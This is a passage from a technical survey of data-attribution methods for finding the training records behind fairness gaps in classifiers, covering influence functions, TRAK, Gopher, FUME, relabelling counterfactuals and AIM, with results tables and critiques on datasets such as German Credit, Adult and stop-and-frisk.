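Worst-group accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points over ordinary training on the four tasks, and on CelebA-Age it was slightly higher than with the real groups. But people still made some of the decisions. Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that the lower-accuracy group would contain 35% of a class's validation cases. On MultiNLI, they examined the components and picked the one that separated sentences with negation from those without. Someone who didn't already suspect negation might have picked a different component.

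They also tried the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories with no predefined groups. They looked at seven classes, and the first component separated the images in ways a person could recognise. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, differed in whether a person was in the picture, and cauliflowers in whether they were cooked. For comparison, they also sorted the validation images by hand and ran ordinary D3M. They gave detailed figures for four classes:

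| Class and harder group | Ordinary training | Auto-D3M | D3M with groups sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf, red coat | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench, by presence of a person | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower, not cooked | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry, not on a plate | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Accuracy on all of ImageNet stayed within 0.3 points of 64.0%. The automatic groups were nearly as good as the human ones for cauliflowers and strawberries and clearly worse for the other two classes. Each class has only 50 test images, which Jain and colleagues also sorted by hand, so a single image can change a result by several points. A person also had to look at the images to say what the groups were.

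### Choosing between influence, Shapley and datamodel scores

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | One trained model, one set of equations per gap and one gradient per record | The model's parameters and gradients | What changes if this record counts slightly less in the full training set? |
| Data Shapley, by sampling | Up to $n$ trainings per random order, over many orders | The data and a way to retrain; no gradients | What does this record contribute on average, over training sets of every size? |
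| Data Shapley, by nearest neighbours | One sort of the training records per held-out person | The data alone, with a sensible measure of similarity | What would this record contribute if the classifier were a nearest-neighbour rule? |
| Datamodels, by TRAK | Up to 100 trained models, with a gradient per record for each | A way to retrain, and gradients | How would the output change with a different subset of the training data? |

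In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared influence functions, TRAK and two other families of gradient methods on several tasks. They left out Data Shapley because it requires retraining. Influence functions did well on logistic regression, and TRAK did best in most of the other settings. On neural networks, no method predicted the effect of removing a single record better than chance. TRAK did much better than chance on the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data.

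Influence functions are therefore the sensible first choice for a logistic regression on a table like Adult, and nearest-neighbour Shapley values are a quick way to look for duplicates that influence functions miss. For a neural network, the analyst should use TRAK if it is feasible to train the model 100 times, and treat its scores as evidence about sets of records rather than individual records. If the model runs on an outside service that allows retraining but gives no access to gradients, Data Shapley is still practical for a few dozen batches or data suppliers, but not for thousands of individual records.

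## Describing the responsible records as a readable group

Scoring records individually gives the analyst a long list to interpret. The top 5% of the Adult training set is 1,628 people, and few analysts could read that many rows and say reliably what they have in common. Reading only the first few can mislead, as it would have with Bhatt and colleagues' law students. A list also gives little hint of a cause. Faults in data often come from a process that treats one kind of person differently, such as a survey question that married people answer for the whole household. With a description like "married men in federal jobs", the analyst knows which form or procedure to examine.

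Gopher, a system Pradhan and colleagues built in 2021, searches for such descriptions directly. It estimates how much the gap would shrink if the analyst deleted each candidate group, then lists the groups with the largest effect for their size.

### How Gopher scores a group

Gopher describes groups by patterns. A pattern is a conjunction of conditions, each comparing one attribute with a fixed value, such as "female and aged 45 or over". Its support, $\text{Sup}(\varphi)$, is the share of training records that meet all the conditions. Let $D(\varphi)$ be those records and $F(D)$, as before, the gap after training on $D$. In these symbols, the pattern is a root cause if

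$$0 \le F(D \setminus D(\varphi)) < F(D),$$

and its causal responsibility, the proportion by which the gap falls, is

$$R(\varphi) = \frac{F(D) - F(D \setminus D(\varphi))}{F(D)}.$$

Gopher ranks patterns by interestingness, which is responsibility divided by support:

$$U(\varphi) = \frac{R(\varphi)}{\text{Sup}(\varphi)}.$$

If two patterns shrink the gap equally, the one with fewer records ranks higher. The formula has a flaw when a deletion pushes the gap past zero. If removing a group takes the gap from 0.19 to −0.05, the group is not a root cause by the definition, but its responsibility is 1.26, higher than that of a group whose removal closes the gap exactly.

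Without a further rule, the top of the list would fill up with near-copies, such as people working under 40 hours and people working under 42. Gopher therefore goes down the ranking and skips any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen. It measures the overlap as the share of the new pattern's records that the chosen pattern also covers:

$$C(\varphi,\varphi') = \frac{|D(\varphi)\cap D(\varphi')|}{|D(\varphi)|}.$$

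This measure depends on the order in which the patterns are ranked. Suppose a pattern with 40 records lies wholly inside one with 200, and the overlap limit is 0.5. If the larger pattern ranks first, Gopher skips the smaller one because its overlap is 1. If the smaller ranks first, the larger has an overlap of only 0.2, so Gopher keeps both.

Gopher's conditions refer only to attributes, not to the label. A pattern can select older women, but not just those with a particular credit rating, so deleting the records it matches removes both correctly and incorrectly labeled ones.

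### Searching without testing every pattern

The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Gopher borrows a search method from frequent itemset mining, a technique first used to find products that shoppers buy together:

1. List every pattern with a single condition, after sorting numerical attributes such as age into a few ranges.
2. Drop those with support below a threshold, usually 5%.
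3. Merge pairs of surviving patterns that differ in only one condition. "Female" and "aged 45 or over" become "female and aged 45 or over".
4. Drop a merged pattern if its support is below the threshold, or if its responsibility is not higher than that of both patterns it came from.
5. Repeat with longer patterns until none survive, then rank everything that remains.

The support rule is safe because adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of records it matches. If a pattern matches too few records, every narrower version of it does too.

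The responsibility rule is a heuristic. Pradhan and colleagues justify it by arguing that longer patterns are harder to read, so an extra condition should produce a larger effect. But a merged pattern covers only some of each parent's records, so the rule requires a smaller deletion to shrink the gap more than a larger one. This can happen when the parent includes people whose removal would widen the gap. For instance, if the gap favours men, deleting all women also deletes the high-earning women who were keeping the gap down, so deleting only a lower-paid group of women may shrink it more.

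The rule can also discard the pattern that the ranking would have put first. Suppose one pattern covers 20% of the records and accounts for 50% of the gap, and a narrower version covers 5% and accounts for 45%. The narrower pattern has the higher interestingness, 9.0 against 2.5, but the search drops it because it accounts for less of the gap.

Gopher estimates responsibility with second-order influence to avoid retraining the model for every candidate. On German Credit, the search examined 2,770 candidates with three conditions in 1.6 seconds, and 62,955 with six conditions in about 25 minutes. For a small neural network trained on Adult, preparing the gradients and the Hessian took about 1,800 seconds, and the search took another 56 seconds. Retraining after a single deletion took just over 10 seconds, so the preparation saves time only if the search tests more than about 180 patterns.

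### Results on loans, incomes and police stops

Pradhan and colleagues retrained the model without each of the top patterns to measure the real change in the statistical parity gap. The last column below divides that change by the pattern's support.

| Data and model | Pattern | Share of training records | Cut in the gap | Cut ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | Women aged 45 or over | 5.00% | 55.2% | 11.0 |
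| | Men aged 45 or over who had repaid all credits on time | 6.25% | 35.8% | 5.7 |
| | No other debtors, 1–4 years in job, instalment rate of 4%, 2 years at address | 5.13% | 14.8% | 2.9 |
| Adult, neural network | Men with a bachelor's degree in private employment | 7.89% | 12.0% | 1.5 |
| | Divorced or separated women aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% | 1.8 |
| | Women with some college who are not wives | 7.39% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
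| New York stop-and-frisk, logistic regression | Black people under 25, stopped outside, not matching a description | 16.89% | 25.6% | 1.5 |
| | Black people aged 25–45, stopped outside, not matching a description | 12.95% | 13.7% | 1.1 |
| | White people seen as casing a victim, not near a crime scene, no violent crime | 7.04% | 8.2% | 1.2 |

In the most striking result, on German Credit, the model rated applicants aged 45 and over as good risks more often than younger ones, and deleting one-twentieth of the records removed 55.2% of that difference. The percentages fit a training set of 800 records, in which case the top pattern covers 40 women. Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) give the original gap as 19.6 points in a later demonstration of the system, *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher*, so the deletion would leave a gap of about 8.8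 points.

Pradhan and colleagues inspected the records in the top patterns and found older people, mostly labelled as low credit risks. Deleting these records weakens the link between age and a good rating. The researchers suggest that the records may contain errors and deserve attention, but deleting them would have the same effect if all 40 women had repaid their loans. Zhu and colleagues describe the top pattern as women under 45. This is probably a slip, because their edit to its records cuts the gap by 42%, the same reduction the original paper reports for editing the records of women aged 45 or over.

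The stop-and-frisk data cover 72,548 people whom New York police stopped, and the model predicts whether officers frisked them. Pradhan and colleagues say that the patterns pick out Black people who were frisked and white people who were not. The first two patterns are more useful leads than the German Credit patterns because they point to a practice that someone could investigate, namely stops of Black people who did not match a suspect's description.

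On Adult, the listed patterns account for little of the gap. In the paper's opening illustration, husbands who work under 40 hours a week for the federal government are a major source of gender bias, but no such pattern appears in the measured results.

### Where Gopher's answers are weak

On German Credit, second-order influence estimates were closer than first-order estimates to the results of retraining, but they greatly underestimated the real effects on the Adult neural network, which had a single layer of ten nodes and was very small even for 2021. Poor estimates affect which patterns Gopher chooses as well as the effect sizes it reports, because it uses the estimates to prune the search and to rank the remaining patterns. If the patterns were ranked by their real effects, the first two for Adult would swap places, as would the last two for stop-and-frisk.

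Pradhan and colleagues compared Gopher with a simpler method, which computes a first-order influence score for each record and then fits a decision tree to predict the score from the record's attributes. Each path down the tree is a pattern. On German Credit, the patterns depended on which software library had fitted the logistic regression. With PyTorch, the first split was on age and the top two patterns agreed with Gopher's. With sklearn, the first split was on the instalment rate, and the resulting patterns were longer and cut the gap by 32.3%, 33.1% and 8%. Every later split in a tree depends on the first, so a small change in the scores can alter all the patterns. Pradhan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for Gopher's patterns, which also depend on the fitted model.

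The tree was not clearly worse on the other two datasets. Its best stop-and-frisk pattern, white people stopped outside who were not thin and did not match a description, covered 13.2% of the records and cut the gap by 27%. Gopher's top pattern covered more records and cut the gap by less. On Adult, one of the tree's patterns covered 5.9% of the records and cut the gap by 11%, a larger cut per record than any of Gopher's three patterns achieved. Gopher's advantage in these experiments therefore comes mainly from its results on German Credit.

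A separate experiment tested whether influence could be used to find records that an attacker had planted to damage the model. A standard outlier detector found none of them, because they resembled the ordinary data. Pradhan and colleagues then grouped similar records into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated second-order influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted records. This test did not use patterns or the lattice search, so it supports the influence estimates more than Gopher's descriptions. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary records those clusters contained, because two clusters that held most of the dataset could contain 70% of the planted records by chance.

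### Random forests and machine unlearning

Influence functions need a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which rules out random forests. Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, replaced the influence estimate with machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if certain records had never been in its training data. They called the system FairDebugger, then renamed it FUME in the published version, *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (2025).

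FUME uses DaRE, a kind of random forest designed to delete records with little computation. The splits near the top of each tree are random, so they hardly depend on the data and rarely need to change. Lower down, each node stores counts of its records and labels for several possible splits, and each leaf stores a list of its records. When the analyst deletes a group, the program updates the counts along the affected paths. If another split would now be better at some node, the program rebuilds only the part of the tree from that node down.

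The effect of deleting a set of records $T$ is

$$\phi_T = \frac{|F(D\setminus T)| - |F(D)|}{|F(D)|},$$

so a negative value means that the gap shrinks. Because the formula uses absolute values, a deletion that takes the gap from 0.19 to −0.05 counts as a 74% reduction, which avoids Gopher's problem with overshooting.

FUME's search resembles Gopher's and has five pruning rules. It drops contradictory patterns, such as "under 50 and over 70", and patterns with too many conditions. It also drops patterns that cover too few records, but keeps those that cover too many, using them only to build narrower patterns and not reporting them. It drops a pattern if deleting its records would not shrink the gap, or would shrink it less than deleting either parent's records. The 2024 version can make this last comparison per record, so that a small pattern with a concentrated effect survives. FUME then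 ranks patterns within a chosen range of support by their total effect, rather than by effect divided by support.

Surve and Pradhan tested the method on five datasets, with support between 5% and 15%. For comparison, they deleted every record in the disadvantaged group that had an unfavourable label.

| Data and protected attribute | Top pattern | Share of records | Cut in the gap | Result of the comparison deletion |
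|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% | 14.8% of records, 85.5% cut |
| Adult, sex | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% of records, 74.4% cut |
| Stop-and-frisk, race | Women | 6.5% | 100% | 44.8% of records, gap reversed and eight times as large |
| Californian incomes, sex | Private employees working overtime | 14.7% | 27.3% | No figure |
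| US medical survey, race | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% | 55.8% of records, 72.2% cut |

Deleting FUME's patterns mostly works better than the comparison deletion and removes far fewer records. On Adult, the comparison deletion also lowered accuracy by nearly 15%, whereas deleting the top pattern raised it by about 1.5%. Gopher's top pattern on Adult was also men with a bachelor's degree, though limited to private employees, which is some reassurance that the pattern is not specific to one method.

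The rankings are less reliable than the percentages suggest. On German Credit, the top-ranked pattern cut the gap by 97.8% and the fifth by 89.9%. If the original gap was about 10 points, as in the example Surve and Pradhan use to introduce the data, those two results differ by about 0.8 points. With 200 test records, a single changed decision moves a group's rate by about one point. The search also tested 2,299 patterns, so the top pattern may rank first partly by chance.

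In the medical data, four of the top five patterns include a cancer diagnosis. One is the diagnosis alone, which covers 6.2% of the records, and removing those records cuts the gap by 71.5%. The other three add only the absence of bronchitis, emphysema or cognitive limitations. FUME doesn't limit overlap between patterns as Gopher does, so an analyst who asks for five explanations may get four versions of the same one.

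The stop-and-frisk result is harder to interpret. Deleting all the women from the training data removed the whole racial gap, which Surve and Pradhan attribute to a correlation between sex and race. They point out that the importance of sex to the model fell by 100%, but this doesn't explain why the racial gap closed. Sex had to lose all its importance because the sex column had only one value after the deletion.

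FUME's results also depend on the fairness metric. In the 2024 experiments on the Adult dataset, deleting the records that matched the best pattern for predictive parity reduced the gap in that metric by only 2.3%. For equalized odds, which compares both true and false positive rates, deleting married people in executive and managerial jobs, 7.9% of the records, cut the gap by 95.9%. That pattern agrees with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding, from a different method, that the gap in missed high earners was much wider among managers than in other jobs.

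DaRE's deletion is exact in the sense that the updated forests have the same distribution as forests trained from scratch, but two forests from that distribution can still have different gaps. On German Credit, the updated and retrained forests gave similar results when the deleted group was small but differed by up to 25% when it held 5–15% of the records. The updates are also slow on large tables. FUME took about two minutes on German Credit, 11 minutes on Adult, and nearly two and a half hours on 139,833 Californian records.

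For other kinds of model, *CausalExplain* (Ashkari and Rezig, 2025) demonstrates a system that needs no access to the model's internal workings. It uses causal graphs, diagrams showing how variables affect each other, to find conditions on the training data that drive a prediction. Because it explains predictions rather than a gap between groups, it is better suited to finding out why the model refused certain applicants than why it refuses women more often than men.

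### Small patterns and broad ones

About 47% of the people in Adult are married, and Pradhan and colleagues report that deleting their records almost eliminates the gap. Yet "married" is missing from Gopher's list, which they attribute to its low interestingness score. That score is divided by support, which does penalise broad patterns. On German Credit, where the top pattern scores 11.0, a pattern covering more than about 9% of the records could not come first even if it closed the gap entirely.

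The Adult figures don't fit this explanation, however. A pattern that closes the whole gap with 47% of the records scores about 2.1, more than any of the three patterns that Gopher listed. Ranked by its real effect, "married" would come first if removing its records cut the gap by more than about 83%. The more likely cause is the influence estimate, which was far too low for this model. Zhu and colleagues' version of Gopher excludes broad patterns with an upper limit on support, which they set at 15%.

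The omission matters because the proposed cause is broad. If married people's records report household income, as Pradhan and colleagues say, the fault affects all of them and favours men because the data contain more married men than married women. An analyst who saw only a pattern covering 5% of the data would inspect about a tenth of the affected records and might mistake a flaw in the survey for a problem with one occupation.

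Closing the gap by deleting half the data is weak evidence for that cause, though. If most of the high earners in Adult are married, a classifier trained on everyone else would predict a low income for nearly all men and nearly all women. The statistical parity gap would close because hardly anyone would receive a favourable prediction, whether or not the married people's incomes were recorded correctly. An analyst who deletes the records matching a broad pattern should therefore check accuracy and each group's rate of favourable predictions as well as the gap.

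Small patterns are practical to check. A bank could pull the files of 40 women in a day or two, and deleting them would leave most of the training set intact. Surve and Pradhan suggest looking for a group of about 3% of the records if the analyst suspects data errors, or about 40% if the analyst suspects systemic bias. This is sensible when the analyst already has a suspicion, but no small group accounts for some gaps. On the Californian incomes, no pattern covering 5–15% of the records cut the gap by more than 27.3%, while patterns covering over 30% cut it by around 70%. Surve and Pradhan attribute this to the size of the dataset. That seems doubtful, because a fixed percentage of a larger dataset contains proportionally more records, and on the 72,546 stop-and-frisk records a pattern covering 6.5% removed the entire gap.

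A readable description also covers some harmless records and misses some harmful ones. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with face photographs, deleting whole categories helped less than deleting images chosen by their individual scores. An analyst may therefore do better to use individual scores for repairs, even when using a pattern to explain the problem to others.

An analyst who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect learns most from a report that gives the best pattern at several sizes, such as 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of the records, with the measured cut in the gap for each. On Adult, the cut rises from 12% for the best of Gopher's small patterns to nearly 100% for "married". Such a jump suggests that the gap is spread across a large part of the data and that searching for a few bad records would waste time. On German Credit, 5% of the records account for more than half the gap, so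 the analyst should start by reading those 40 records.

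## Asking what would change if labels or attributes were different

Suppose the analyst reads the files of the 40 older women in German Credit and suspects that loan officers rated them too generously. The analyst can test this by keeping the records, changing the ratings and retraining. Deleting the records would be a worse test, because it would also discard the women's savings and job histories, which may be accurate. The analyst might also ask how the gap would change if some records had come from another group, or had a different value for an attribute such as marital status.

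### From deleting a record to replacing it

Influence functions can estimate these effects with little extra work. Deleting record $k$ takes its gradient $g_k$ out of training, while replacing it also puts in the gradient $\hat g_k$ of the altered record $\hat z_k$. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, therefore minimise

$$R(\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(\hat z_k,\theta).$$

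Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ completes the swap, and the same derivation as for deletion gives the change in the gap:

$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla G(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\left(g_k - \hat g_k\right).$$

Yao and Liu subtract the new gap from the old one, so a high score means the replacement shrinks the gap.

In the fifteen-record example, group A has 6 positives among 10 records, group B has 1 among 5, and the gap is 0.40. Relabelling one of B's negative records as positive changes that record's gradient from 0.20 to −0.80. The difference is 1.00, so B's predicted rate rises by $\frac{1}{15} \times 3 \times 1.00 = 0.20$.

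| Change to one record | Predicted change in the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a negative record from B | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| Relabel a negative record in B as positive | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| Move a positive record from A to B | −0.200 | −0.178 |

Relabelling has four times the effect of deletion here. The difference can be much greater in logistic regression, where a record's gradient is $(p-y)x$, with $p$ the predicted probability of a positive label. If the model gives a record's own label a probability of 95%, deleting the record removes a gradient of only $0.05x$, while relabelling it changes the gradient by $x$, twenty times as much. Ranking records by the effect of relabelling them can therefore put ordinary, well-predicted records near the top.

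Yao and Liu found that changing labels in COMPAS produced higher influence values than changing groups or features, and they advise practitioners to be particularly careful about mislabelling. The advice is sensible, but the high values are weak evidence for it, because relabelling produces high values even when every label is correct.

### What wrong labels do to a fairness metric

Label errors are common. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,000 comments from a Google emotions dataset that found 30% were mislabelled. The paper studies how label errors affect calibration error in the largest and smallest groups of each dataset. Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

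They first kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. On an income task, flipping 10% changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Next they flipped training labels instead and retrained the models. Flipping as few as 5% could significantly change the metrics for the smaller groups. In both experiments, the smaller group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the larger group's on every dataset.

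Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the smaller group has too few correct labels left for the model to learn its pattern. They also suggest that a smaller proportion of the larger group's labels is wrong, but random flipping makes about the same proportion wrong in both groups. Training methods designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem. On an image task, these methods kept calibration steady for the larger group until about 25% of labels were wrong, but calibration for the smaller group, which made up 30% of the data, was sensitive even to low error rates. The researchers acknowledge that real errors may do less damage than random flips. Real errors could also do more damage if they mostly disadvantage one group.

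Adebayo and colleagues calculate how a disparity metric responds to a small change in each training label, to find the labels that affect it most. For logistic regression, the resulting score has the same magnitude as the replacement score for relabelling. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, they flipped the 20% of labels with the most influence on calibration and trained for one more epoch. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

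They also prove that, when the loss has a single well-defined minimum, relabelling the harmfully influential records in a group and retraining does not worsen that group's calibration error. The theorem's condition depends on the labels' influence, not on whether they are correct, so an analyst could satisfy it by falsifying accurate records.

Yao and Liu looked for evidence that wrong labels contribute to gaps in real data. Relabelling high-scoring records worked well on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, but not on 1,000 synthetic records whose labels were all correct. When they added errors to the synthetic labels and relabelled the top 10% of records, the remaining statistical parity gap was between 0.05 and 6.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when the labels were clean. This is consistent with wrong labels contributing to the gaps, but they report only the gap after relabelling, so part of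 the difference could be because the data with added errors had a smaller gap to begin with.

### Finding the few labels behind one decision

A person who receives an unfavourable prediction may care less about the gap than about whether a few biased labels decided their case. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* describes a search for a counterfactual dataset, a copy of the training data with a few labels flipped that reverses one person's prediction after retraining. Trying every copy is impossible, because with 10,000 records and ten flips there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ of them.

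The search works as follows:

1. Choose which training labels may change, for example those of people in the same protected group and with the same outcome as the person's prediction.
2. Score each record by its weight in a linear regression. The regression's prediction for a person with features $x$ is $\sum_i w_i y_i$, where $w = x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ and $X$ holds the training features, so a larger $|w_i|$ means that label $i$ matters more.
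3. Score each record again by how many of the network's hidden units are on or off for both the record and the person, giving more weight to later layers.
4. Average the two scores, flip the top label, retrain the network, and check the prediction. If it has not changed, flip the top two, and continue up to a fixed limit.

For linear regression, flipping the labels with the largest weights moves the prediction furthest within the limit on flips, provided each flip pushes it in the right direction. For a neural network, ranking labels by weight is only a heuristic. Retraining confirms that any dataset the search returns does change the prediction, but a failed search does not prove that no such dataset exists.

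The researchers tested small networks with two hidden layers. On German Credit, they tried every permitted single flip and found that one label among 600 could reverse the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The search found all 38. For larger datasets they allowed changes to 0.1% of the labels and tested 200 people in each:

| Dataset | Most labels flipped | Predictions reversed by the search | Reversed by random flips |
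|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank marketing | 19 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult | 28 | 44 | 15 |

On the Adult dataset, the search took an average of 196 seconds per person, about 190 of which were spent on retraining and checking. The researchers left influence functions out of the comparison because, on a dataset of 389 training records, those methods took between just under one hour and 70 hours per person. Those times are surprising for a network with about 2,300 parameters, because a computer should be able to invert its Hessian in seconds or minutes. The times may therefore reflect the software or its settings more than the methods.

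A reversed prediction shows that the decision depended on a few labels, but not that those labels were biased. Random flips also reversed 15 of the 200 Adult predictions, which suggests that some decisions were fragile. The researchers fixed the random seed to isolate the effect of the labels, so they did not test whether a new seed alone would change the same people's predictions.

### Changing the group or another attribute

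Changing a person's group takes more work than changing a label. In Yao and Liu's Adult experiments, sex is not among the classifier's inputs, so editing only that column would have no effect. The other attributes have to change with it. To turn a woman's record into a man's, they proceed in four steps:

1. Separate the training records of women and men.
2. Train one neural network to convert women's records into records that a second network cannot tell from real men's, with a penalty for changing a record too much.
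3. Run the woman's record through the first network to get the new attributes.
4. Label the new record with the original classifier's prediction for it.

They use the same procedure for other attributes, such as race in Adult or being over 45 in COMPAS. They call each property they change a concept. They also treat deletion as a concept, with an empty record as the altered version.

The fourth step is the weakest because it takes labels from the classifier whose bias is under investigation. It also replaces a recorded outcome with a prediction. If a woman earned a high income but the model predicted a low one, her male version may receive a low-income label, in which case the score will combine the effects of changing her group and changing her label.

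The faces generated for the CelebA photographs were too similar to the originals to improve fairness much, so Yao and Liu used each generated face to find a similar real photograph from the other group. The altered version of a woman's record is therefore a photograph of a different person, a man.

Replacing the highest-scoring records and retraining reduced all three measured gaps, and changing the group helped most with statistical parity. In another test, adding extra copies of high-earning men's records to Adult raised the statistical parity gap from 16.1 to 42.6 points. Almost all the records that scored highest for a change of sex were men's, as they should have been. On COMPAS, the influence estimates had a roughly linear relationship with the actual changes, but that check deleted records in batches of 100 and measured a smooth substitute for the gap, so it did not test replacement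 directly.

Gopher, which searches for readable patterns, can also suggest editing records instead of deleting them. Pradhan and colleagues keep the labels fixed and look for a single change that, applied to every record in a pattern, shrinks the gap as much as possible. They estimate its effect from one step of gradient descent, then move any impossible value to the nearest permitted one.

On German Credit, changing the records of women aged 45 or over to men under 45 cut the gap by 42.0%, less than the 55.2% from deleting them. In the stop-and-frisk data, editing worked better than deletion for records of white people seen as casing a victim away from a crime scene. Changing these records to show people near a crime scene but not casing a victim cut the gap by 13.7%, compared with 8.2% for deletion. These edits help identify the attributes through which a group affects the gap, but they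 are not plausible corrections, since the bank is unlikely to have recorded both the wrong sex and the wrong age for 40 older women.

### Comparing similar people in different groups

An analyst can compare a woman's record with those of similar real men instead of inventing a male version of it. *AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons to score how much historical bias each record carries. The method needs no trained classifier, so it measures unequal treatment in the labels rather than a record's effect on a model's gap between groups.

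Two people are comparable if no numerical attribute differs by more than a set amount and no more than a set number of categories differ. AIM links comparable people in a network and calculates a similarity $\sigma_{ij}$ from random walks through it, so two people can be similar through a chain of intermediate cases. It then gives each record a credibility score, the similarity-weighted share of people in the same group who have the same label:

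$$\hat c_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\,a_j=a_i} \mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]\,\sigma_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,a_j=a_i}\sigma_{ij}}.$$

The bias score is the weighted share of similar people in the other group who have the opposite label, with more credible records counting for more:

$$\hat b_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\,a_j\ne a_i} \mathbf{1}[y_j\ne y_i]\,\hat c_j\,\sigma_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,a_j\ne a_i}\hat c_j\,\sigma_{ij}}.$$

Suppose a bank refused a woman a loan, and three male applicants are equally similar to her. The bank approved two of them, each with a credibility of 0.9, and refused the third, whose credibility is 0.3. Her bias score is $1.8/2.1 \approx 0.86$. An analyst can look up the two approved men and judge whether the comparison is fair.

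Liu and colleagues give two examples from Adult that show how much depends on that judgement. The first is a married professional woman of 32 with a low income, whose score is 0.996. Three high-earning men account for 0.815 of it. They resemble her in age, education and hours, but they had larger capital gains, and she worked for local government while none of them did. The second is a married man with a high income and a score of 0.709, of which 0.464 comes from one divorced woman with a low income. If married people's records report household income, as Pradhan and colleagues say, those two people's labels measure different things, and the score reflects how the survey recorded income more than it reflects discrimination.

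On synthetic data, AIM identified biased records with 97.0% to 99.8% accuracy. Both groups came from the same distribution before Liu and colleagues added the bias, so similar people in the two groups deserved the same label, which is not guaranteed for real groups.

Deleting high-scoring records from Adult cut a neural network's equalized odds gap between men and women from 11.6 to 7.3 points, averaged over five data splits, while accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.7%. The original gap varied by 5.6 points between splits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. AIM's deletion rule removes only low-earning women from Adult. As in the fifteen-record example, this tends to shrink a statistical parity gap even if every label is fair. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues showed that their deletions did better than random ones. A stricter comparison would delete random records from the same group with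 the same label.

### Whether the altered record is a possible one

A different label is usually easy to imagine, since the same applicant could have received the loan, but a different sex or race is harder to imagine. If the analyst changes only the sex in a married man's record in the Adult dataset, the record describes a woman who is still listed as a husband. If the analyst changes other attributes too, someone has to decide which ones.

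*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a common test for discrimination, which is whether a person would have been treated better if only their race had been different. Many statisticians doubt that this question makes sense. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that they require a cause to be something an experimenter could change, at least in principle, and nobody can assign a person a new race.

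*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes the deeper objection that social patterns partly make up what sex is, just as beliefs and practices make up a religion. Causal diagrams often show sex as a separate item with arrows to its effects, such as a student's choice of department. That assumes sex would still mean the same thing if those arrows changed or disappeared. If some of these effects are part of what sex is, an analyst cannot switch sex while keeping its social features fixed.

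Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the answer depends on which imagined world counts as similar enough to ours. Their example is Nora, a Latina woman with an income of 40,000 dollars whose mortgage application is refused. One analyst might imagine a white Nora with the same income, and another might imagine the income she would have had if she had grown up white. The two could reach opposite conclusions about whether her ethnicity caused the refusal. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) raises the same problem for race, which correlates with many other attributes for historical reasons, and finds no general way to decide which of them an analyst should adjust.

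Defenders of these counterfactuals reply that "changing race" is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together (*Counterfactual Fairness*, 2017). For example, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on identical job applications. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* credits Greiner and Rubin (2011) with this focus on perception, and notes the criticism that perceived race is only one part of race. It also reports VanderWeele and Robinson's (2014) suggestion to study changes to factors such as education and income.

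The reply about perception works well for a loan officer who reads a name on a form, but less well for a training record, which also reflects years of schooling and work that came before the form.

Replacement influence can still be computed despite the objection, because an analyst can always change a value in the table and retrain, and the resulting gap is a fact about the classifier. The objection applies when the analyst presents the edited record as the one this woman would have had if she had been a man. Yao and Liu avoid that claim by stating that their work is not causal inference. AIM does not invent records, but its limits on who counts as comparable still determine whether a difference in occupation or marital status is treated as a legitimate reason for unequal pay or as part of the inequality.

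An analyst can report exactly which columns changed and try more than one version. On the Adult dataset, one version could change only sex, another could also change "husband" to "wife", and a third could adjust occupation and hours. If the gap hardly moves until the relationship column changes, the analyst can then check how the survey recorded married people's incomes, without having to settle what sex is.

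## Checking the scores against retraining and planted errors

An attribution score predicts what would happen if the analyst changed the data, and that prediction can be wrong. Researchers check scores in three main ways. They retrain models on altered data and compare the results with the predictions. They plant errors in the data and check whether the scores can be used to find them. They also delete the highest-scoring records and measure the gap between groups on people whose data wasn't used in the scoring. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the analyst needs to know which test a "validated" method passed.

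### Comparing predictions with retrained models

The most direct check is correlation with leave-one-out effects. The analyst picks some training records, retrains once without each, and correlates the measured changes with the predicted ones. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, did this for every record in a linear model, where each retraining takes little compute. When they compared the 10% of records that each method would remove, influence functions and exact retraining disagreed on fewer than 50 of roughly 4,000 records.

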